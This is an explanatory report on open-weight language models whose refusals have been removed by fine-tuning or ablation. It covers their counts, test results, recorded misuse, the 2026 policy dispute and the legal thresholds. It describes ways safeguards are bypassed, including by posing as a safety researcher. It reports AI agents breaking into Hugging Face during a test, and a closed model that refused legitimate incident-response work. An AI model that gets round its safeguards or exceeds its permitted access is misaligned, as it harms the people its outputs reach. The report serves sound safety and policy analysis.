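In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues found 11,598 "uncensored" language models in data collected up to July 2025. Installing and testing every candidate would have taken too long, so they inferred each model's status from its description and its links to other models and datasets. A model descended from a known uncensored one, or trained on data known to contain harmful text, was probably uncensored too. They trained a classifier on these links and applied it to 17,104 candidates.

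The count includes any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, is the unmodified first model from the French company Mistral. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, and the ten most popular models account for 47% of it. At least seven of those ten are original releases by their developers, so the total is a poor measure of demand for modified models.

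Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories up to 9 September 2025 by searching names, tags and descriptions for words suggesting that someone had removed a model's safeguards. A repository is an online folder that usually holds one model but may hold several. The search terms also included "roleplay", which brings in models made for interactive fiction. The search would miss modified models whose publishers did not advertise the change.

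Both totals contain many copies. Of the 11,598 models in Lin and colleagues' count, 8,647 (about three-quarters) were compressed versions of others, which store each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Excluding them leaves 2,951. Sokhansanj found that more than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware, and that one account held 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total.

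Hugging Face hosted over two million models at the time, so the 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj identified were about 0.4% of the total. Their 43.1 million recorded downloads were only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model.

### The counts of 2026

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by refusal ablation, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News. The Financial Times investigated the same trend with the AI security company Alice. Its article *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried by The Irish Times, attributed more than 3,500 models to a single ablation tool, citing the tool's creator.

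ThreatDown (2026), a company that sells security services, found 6,644 models that their publishers advertised as free of guardrails. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models had such tags in July. CBS News reported a much larger figure from the UK non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

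| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | about 179 million in total |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | repositories matching a list of keywords | 8,608 | 43.1 million in total |
| NPR | 2026 | refusal-ablated models | over 6,000 | not given |
| Financial Times | 2026 | models made with one tool, according to its creator | over 3,500 | 13 million in total |
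| ThreatDown | published July 2026 | models advertised as free of guardrails | 6,644 | 22 million in 30 days |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | models with tags for removed safeguards | over 6,500 | not given |
| Tech Against Terrorism, through CBS News | late September 2026 | repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | over 29,000 | not given |

The counts in the table do not form a time series. Read as one, they would show the number of modified models falling by almost half after July 2025, then more than quadrupling between July and September 2026. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* puts the busiest month for new models at 822, in April 2026. Three months at that rate would add about 2,500 models, so most of the gap of more than 22,000 between the July and September counts must come from differences in what each group chose to count.

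ThreatDown's monthly figures start at 75 new models in July 2025, whereas Lin and colleagues, using a broader definition, counted 872 new models in March of that year. A rise within one source is better evidence of growth than a comparison between sources. NPR reported a tenfold increase, and ThreatDown's monthly figures also rose.

Downloads are an even less reliable measure of how many people use these models. Hugging Face publishes downloads per repository, not per person, and Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine each time may download it each time. ThreatDown's figure of 22 million downloads in a month averages about 3,300 per model, which could represent far fewer than 3,300 people. The counts also exclude copies obtained elsewhere, and Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other platforms.

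### Fine-tuned and ablated models

Lin and colleagues identified how publishers had made most of the models on their list. Apart from the compressed copies, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning, 744 from merging existing models and 548 from refusal ablation. Only 562 of the trained models came with a description of the training method. Publishers used LoRA or a similar method for 523 of these and trained all the weights for the other 39.

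In mid-2025, fine-tuned models outnumbered ablated ones by about three to one. By 2026, ablated models were more common, according to research cited by NPR from NCITE, a consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. New software had automated ablation. The creator of one such tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Tech Against Terrorism found that altered versions of popular open models usually appeared in less than three days.

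The two methods have similar effects on refusals. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 12 models of each kind and to their originals. The fine-tuned models answered 77.6% of the requests, compared with 20.6% for the originals, and the ablated models answered 68.0%, compared with 12.5%. In Sokhansanj's test, 20 models modified by various methods answered an average of 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Some models advertised as uncensored therefore still refuse a fair number of requests.

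Fine-tuning can also add skill, which ablation does not. Publishers advertised 413 of the models on Lin and colleagues' list for offensive cybersecurity and 3,446 for sexual role-play, with some models in more than one category. Lin and colleagues tested whether models complied and how harmful their answers were, but not whether the 413 cybersecurity models were better at hacking than the models they came from.

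### Image generators

Some developers removed sexual images from the training data of their open image generators, and users have fine-tuned the models on a large scale to produce such images again. Other users have fine-tuned image generators to depict particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted nearly 35,000 publicly available model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people. These variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of them were for depicting women.

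These variants differ from most of the text models counted above because the training adds a specific person's appearance, which the original model lacked. The number of variants shows how widely people have used fine-tuning for this purpose. It can't be used to estimate how many fake images exist or how many people they have harmed, because one variant can produce any number of images.

### Recorded misuse

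Much of the documented use of modified language models is commercial and sexual. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications built on uncensored open models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service with over 14,000 active users ran renamed copies of two uncensored models and reportedly offered scenarios involving child sexual abuse. This is evidence of misuse in a working product, but the company also sold access to closed models, so the study does not show which model produced any particular conversation.

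The evidence on terrorism is much thinner. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) said in July that it had documented more than 30 public cases involving AI, and The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) gives their combined death toll as more than 70. The article describes one case, a car bombing in New Delhi in November 2025, and reports that a member of the group behind it had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. ChatGPT is a closed product, so this attack is evidence about AI misuse in general, not about modified weights. The combined death toll also does not show how many people would have survived if the attackers had not used AI.

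In October, Tech Against Terrorism reported that one chatbot was the only evidence it had found of terrorists or extremist groups using models with their safeguards removed. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes that case. A self-described National Socialist took a model whose refusals had been removed, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a number with neo-Nazi associations. Nobody has connected the chatbot to an attack.

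Security companies also describe a limited role for modified models in cybercrime. ThreatDown found that criminals increasingly rent access to mainstream frontier models instead of building their own. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that criminals mostly rely on manipulating commercial models. Rapid7 (2026) lists fine-tuned open-weight models among the usual components of criminal AI services, alongside manipulative prompts and repackaged commercial products. All three companies sell protection against such threats, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger but no obvious reason to understate the role of modified models.

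Privately run models leave few traces, so a lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence that no harm occurred than it would be for a hosted service. Investigators may have to seize a person's computer to learn which model they used.

### Forum claims

Anecdotes fill part of the gap in the evidence. NPR relays an example from the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, in which someone in a chat room supporting Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was advised to use ablation software. These posts show that people in these online spaces know about modified models and are interested in them, but not that the first person was telling the truth or that the second defrauded anyone.

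In a more systematic search, Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Most of the 32 promoted applications. In some of the others, experienced users taught people how to build alternatives to paid criminal services. The search relied on models' names, so it would have missed sellers who hid which model their product used.

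### Demonstrations in the laboratory

The most dramatic figures come from tests in which researchers pose as criminals. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reports that Alice ablated six models and gave each 110 dangerous requests, and that the modified models answered between 96% and 100% of them. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 scored 97 out of 100 for safety before ablation and about 3 afterwards. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 ablated models in the test failed.

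The same test found many weaknesses in ordinary models. Of the 134 it ranked, 81 gave a complete answer to at least one of 627 requests, and another 51 gave some useful advice. Models gave usable answers to just under 2% of requests from a user who claimed to be a terrorist, and to 16.9% from one who claimed to be a safety researcher. Lying about who you are takes less effort than modifying a model, and it also works on closed models. But a model that answers a sixth of such requests is still far more restrictive than one that answers nearly all of them.

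Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark measures whether a model supplies what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it". Measuring the harm that a modified model adds would require comparing people who have it with similar people who don't.

### Do the models help a novice?

In 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They held a hackathon in which participants posed as attackers trying to obtain a pandemic virus and put openly malicious questions to two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, one of which had been fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The version without this fine-tuning usually refused, but the researchers judged that the fine-tuned one gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed.

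Critics objected that the study had no control group using only the internet. Without one, the study could show that the modified model answered more readily than the original, but not that it gave people information they couldn't have found with a search engine. The study also tested only whether participants could obtain information, and none of them had to make anything work in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) addressed both problems. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models while attempting laboratory tasks chosen to represent the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of those with language models did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

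These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. A rough 95% interval for the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The plausible range for the difference in success rates runs from about 9 percentage points worse with language models to about 6 points better. This rules out a very large benefit for novices, but the models could still have nearly doubled a success rate of 6.6%. The group with language models also did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

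The trial ran from June to August 2025, and open models such as GLM-5.2, which anyone can modify, have since become more capable than those the novices used. Hong and colleagues also did not compare an original model with a version that a third party had fine-tuned, so their result doesn't show how much removing refusals or adding specialist training would help. The trial tested only novices, and a trained biologist might get more from the same model or might need it less.

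### Uses for models that refuse less

Refusals can also block legitimate work. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues that soldiers need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. The paper introduces tests of how often models refuse military questions, applies them to 31 public models and tries refusal ablation as a remedy. In NPR's report, a researcher at NCITE suggests that police could use modified models to simulate possible attacks, and the head of Alice says such models are useful in security research.

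SC Media reports that some security firms find models without refusals valuable for advanced red-teaming, in which a company has its own defences attacked to find weaknesses, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Most private uses are probably more mundane. Lin and colleagues found 229 open-source applications using uncensored models and classed only 14 as malicious. The others did things like process documents and run voice assistants, which may not have required an uncensored model.

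The best-documented benefit comes from a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI later identified as its own models, running with reduced refusals during a test of their hacking ability. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face's security team first asked a closed model from a leading US company to analyse the evidence, but its safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face said such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

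The team switched to GLM-5.2 and used it to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Running the model on Hugging Face's own machines also kept sensitive information about the attack inside the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders in the middle of an incident need tools that will examine malicious code and won't get their accounts flagged. His company's business depends on open models, but in this case a refusal did hinder the team's defence.

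Neither Forlini nor ThreatDown, which also describes the incident, mentions any fine-tuning or ablation of GLM-5.2. The model complied readily in SaferAI's tests, so the team probably had no refusals to remove. The case shows the value of a capable model that refuses less and runs on the user's own machines. A closed model with fewer restrictions for approved defenders could also have refused less, but the team would still have had to send the evidence to outside servers.

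## 2026: the dispute over rules for releasing open weights

In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, US officials were reacting to Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the model as approaching the performance of the leading American models. Reports soon followed that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

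Technology companies answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. PPC Land (2026) reports that 77 organisations signed that day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports a total of 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*.

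### Where the two sides agree

The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei makes the same point and adds that guardrails are very hard to apply to open models and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

The signatories and Amodei also agree on much of the economic case. The signatories argue that open models create competition, let start-ups and public institutions build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and let customers adapt a model without depending on one supplier. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

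Amodei also denies that Anthropic ever sought a ban. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This seems right for harmful fine-tuning, since a person who wants a model without refusals can download the file regardless of the rules for companies.

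Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips, hosting and software that people use to run open ones.

### Defence and outside scrutiny

The signatories' main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after a closed model blocked its investigation supports this. But attackers get the same open model, so whether its release favors defenders depends on which side can do more with it.

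Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders, citing biology. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case, as he illustrates with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The argument is weaker for hacking, because a defender who finds a flaw in a program can often fix it quickly. A general claim about whether broad access favours attackers or defenders is therefore unlikely to hold in both fields.

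The signatories also argue that openness improves safety because many outside researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as they do with open-source software. Some research on fine-tuning supports the claim that outsiders can examine models and find weaknesses. Outsiders exposed the weaknesses of RepNoise and TAR because they could attack the published weights, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible.

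The comparison with open-source software works less well for fixing flaws. When researchers fix a flaw in an open-source program, users install the new version because the flaw puts them at risk. Someone who fine-tunes a model for misuse has no such reason to adopt a safer version and can keep the old file. Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as they are to make them easier.

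The signatories add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The break-ins by closed models in 2026 and the successful attacks on fine-tuning services support the first claim. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider of a closed model can correct it for every user afterwards.

Finally, the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Regulators can reasonably wait for evidence of common harms such as fraud before responding, but evidence of a rare catastrophe would come after the weights had spread, when a new rule could affect only later models.

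### Which version to test

Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing instead of a ban. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He also supports tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

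David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to any such agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI". According to Fortune (2026), he expects a queue of models awaiting approval and thinks the rule would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt it. Exempting weaker models would shorten the queue. The objection about China is harder to answer for open weights, since an attacker can download a model from a country that doesn't test. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because that is in its own interest.

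The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. It recommends regulating by capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of by openness alone.

Amodei does not say in his post whether testers should fine-tune a model before judging it. That choice could decide the outcome for an open model with strong refusals, as it did for gpt-oss, which scored zero on OpenAI's biology questions until the team trained it further. Casper and colleagues hold that developers can't fully assess an open model's risk without testing it after tampering. On this view, publishing a model also releases every version others can readily make from it, so testers should judge the most dangerous of those versions.

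Few developers have worked this way. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten open model families, the most downloaded 2025 release from each of ten organisations. The documentation for six mentioned curating training data for safety, but only that for gpt-oss reported a test of deliberately modified versions. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing modified copies. Developers may have used techniques they did not report. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported testing modified versions of Inkling.

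A rule requiring such tests would also have to specify the attack, because a developer could otherwise choose one that its model happens to withstand. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of a model's weights), merging models and compressing them among the changes that can weaken safeguards, and they know of no testing framework that covers all such changes. Testers also disagree about whether to measure an attack in training steps, tokens, computation or human effort.

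### Absolute and marginal risk

Others judge a release only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. Kapoor and colleagues argued for this standard in 2024, and OpenAI used it when concluding that gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities of existing open models. The standard is attractive because blocking a release achieves little if an attacker can get equivalent help from another model or a search engine.

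Worst-case testing and marginal risk are compatible, because one can supply a figure for the other:

marginal risk = risk from the worst modified version − risk from what attackers can already use

The disagreement is over whether to limit the risk that a release adds or the total risk once the model is available. If the limit applies only to the added risk, danger can build up in small steps, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Suppose a rule blocked any model that raised an attacker's chance of success by more than five percentage points. Six releases could each add four points, for a total of 24, without breaking the rule.

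The answer also depends on the baseline the developer subtracts. If the baseline includes closed models, it should count only the help those models give with their safeguards in place. Otherwise, the open release will seem to add less than it does. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones. They expect that some models could enable serious misuse if released openly, while others might be dangerous however they were released.

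### How long a closed model's limits last

An open model of similar ability also weakens the limits on closed models. If a closed model refuses to help with a task, an attacker can wait for an open model that does it equally well, then remove that model's refusals. The restriction therefore protects people for roughly as long as open models lag behind, plus the time it takes to modify one. Altered versions of popular open models usually appear within three days, so the lag accounts for almost all of that period.

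In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the general lag at about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cybersecurity tasks. Casper and colleagues had cited earlier estimates of six to 12 months. Amodei attributes part of China's progress to distillation, which he says can bring its best models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

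These estimates compare benchmark scores, and models with equal scores can still differ in the particular capability a developer has withheld. An average can hide a large gap in one subject. Even within cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. A developer may also have trained its model heavily on the kinds of tasks found in public benchmarks.

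The closed model in the comparison may not be the strongest version either. Google, for example, gives approved organisations a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash with extra cybersecurity training, and an open model that matches the public version could still be behind the restricted one. The comparison can also understate an open model's capabilities. An open model with a lower overall score may match a closed one in a single dangerous subject, or surpass it after specialist fine-tuning.

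Even a short lag can be useful if defenders act during it. A few months may be enough for security teams to get early access to a new model and repair the flaws it finds. The same few months would achieve much less against a new virus, based on Amodei's own estimate of how long biological defences take.

### What the law requires of people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. The Act does not state when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the new version. In guidelines issued that July, the European Commission (2025) said that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training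 computation as an indication of such a change.

Training computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. For someone who trains the whole of the same model, *N* is the same on both sides, and the test becomes

D_modification > D_original / 3

The modifier would therefore need more than a third as much training text as the original developer used. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Even Minerva used only 10%, and refusal ablation involves almost no training.

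A modifier often won't know how much computation the original developer used. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed number. For models with systemic risk, a category that normally begins at 10²⁵ operations, the number is a third of 10²⁵. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes

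6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The first limit is nearly 800,000 times higher than this and the second is about 8,000 times higher, even though 10 million tokens is far more text than the hundred or fewer examples that removed refusals in 2023.

The Commission's general test and its numerical one can therefore give different results. Removing a very capable model's refusals might significantly change its systemic risk while using very little computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third rule as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider, but also says that each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

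A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, and follow copyright rules for that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the new model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. When customers use a fine-tuning service, the company running it may count as the modifier, because the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor.

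This leaves the original developer with most of the responsibility when someone removes a model's refusals. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. But the developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the refusals, which suggests that its risk assessment should cover this. Publishing a model under an open-source licence does not exempt the developer from these duties if the model has systemic risk.

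Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, but that cannot retrieve weights already downloaded. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission planned to review its computation threshold for systemic risk in 2026 but gave lower priority to the other criteria.

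California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. New York adopted nearly the same definition in the final version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

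| Rule | When a fine-tuned version is covered | Computation in the 70-billion-weight example |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, model with systemic risk | more than a third of the original training, or of 10²⁵ if unknown | about 800,000 times below the fixed limit |
| EU guidelines, other general-purpose model | more than a third of the original training, or of 10²³ if unknown | about 8,000 times below the fixed limit |
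| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | total above 10²⁶, including the original training | adds less than 0.00001% of the limit |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | at least 3 × 10²⁵ spent on fine-tuning a covered model | about 7 million times below the limit |

The state laws count training operations as a running total, so if an open model is already above 10²⁶, any fine-tuned version is too, however little computation the fine-tuning took. Whether the person who fine-tuned it becomes a regulated developer depends on how courts read the definitions. SB 53 covers those who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes New York's count as including modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding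 foundation model". California's separate category of large developers starts at annual revenue of $500 million, which excludes nearly everyone who publishes modified models.

Many open models may never reach 10²⁶ operations. A model that uses 32 billion weights for each token, as Kimi K2.5 does, would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens to do so. Legislators considered wider definitions but dropped them. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had a separate category for fine-tuned models, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version removed this provision.

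Thresholds based on computation can cover a company that retrains a model on a very large scale, but they don't cover someone who removes a model's refusals, or most of the fine-tuning that teaches new skills. Raising or lowering the thresholds modestly would not change this. To cover refusal removal, a law would have to regulate the result of the change or require the original developer to test for it before release.

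### Releasing in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can give a small group access first and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls the model. Z.ai did this for a short time with GLM-5.3, giving the model to selected security partners before publishing the weights.

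A fine-tuning service can also be one of the stages of a release. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer would leave customers' data largely unrestricted at this stage, because it wants to see what people would do with the open model. Malicious customers would have little reason to disguise their data. The stage could therefore reveal common forms of misuse, but a patient attacker could avoid observation by waiting for the weights to be released.

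Another design, split deployment, runs some of a model's layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. This slows the model down because the two parts have to exchange information for every token, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also tie a model to particular secure hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current frameworks for this kind of encryption can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

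All of these measures are temporary if the developer intends to publish the full weights. Amodei suggests that modular training, which AE Studio and Anthropic have researched, could be a more lasting solution because a developer could delete the dangerous modules before release.

### What hosting platforms can do

After a model's release, the platforms that distribute modified versions are among the few places where anyone can intervene. EU law puts little direct pressure on them as hosts, because the Commission's guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model to an online repository as the provider, rather than the company hosting the repository. Hosts therefore mainly enforce their own rules, and Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break those rules.

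Scale is part of the problem. A platform could test suspicious models, but running and attacking each one is expensive, and new uploads arrive constantly. It could instead compare weights to try to identify the original model behind a file. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the models on a platform the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Those methods also fail on models made by merging several others.

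Developers could make tracing easier by putting a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights. But ordinary fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current watermarks undetectable, and most shared modified models have gone through at least one of these. Even a durable watermark would identify only the model's origin, so the platform would still have to find out what the modification did.

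Hugging Face would not need any of this technology to find the thousands of models whose names or tags indicate that someone has removed their safeguards. It could use a keyword search, as researchers did when they counted them. It would then have to decide whether to remove models that some people use for security research or fiction, knowing that many are also available on other platforms.
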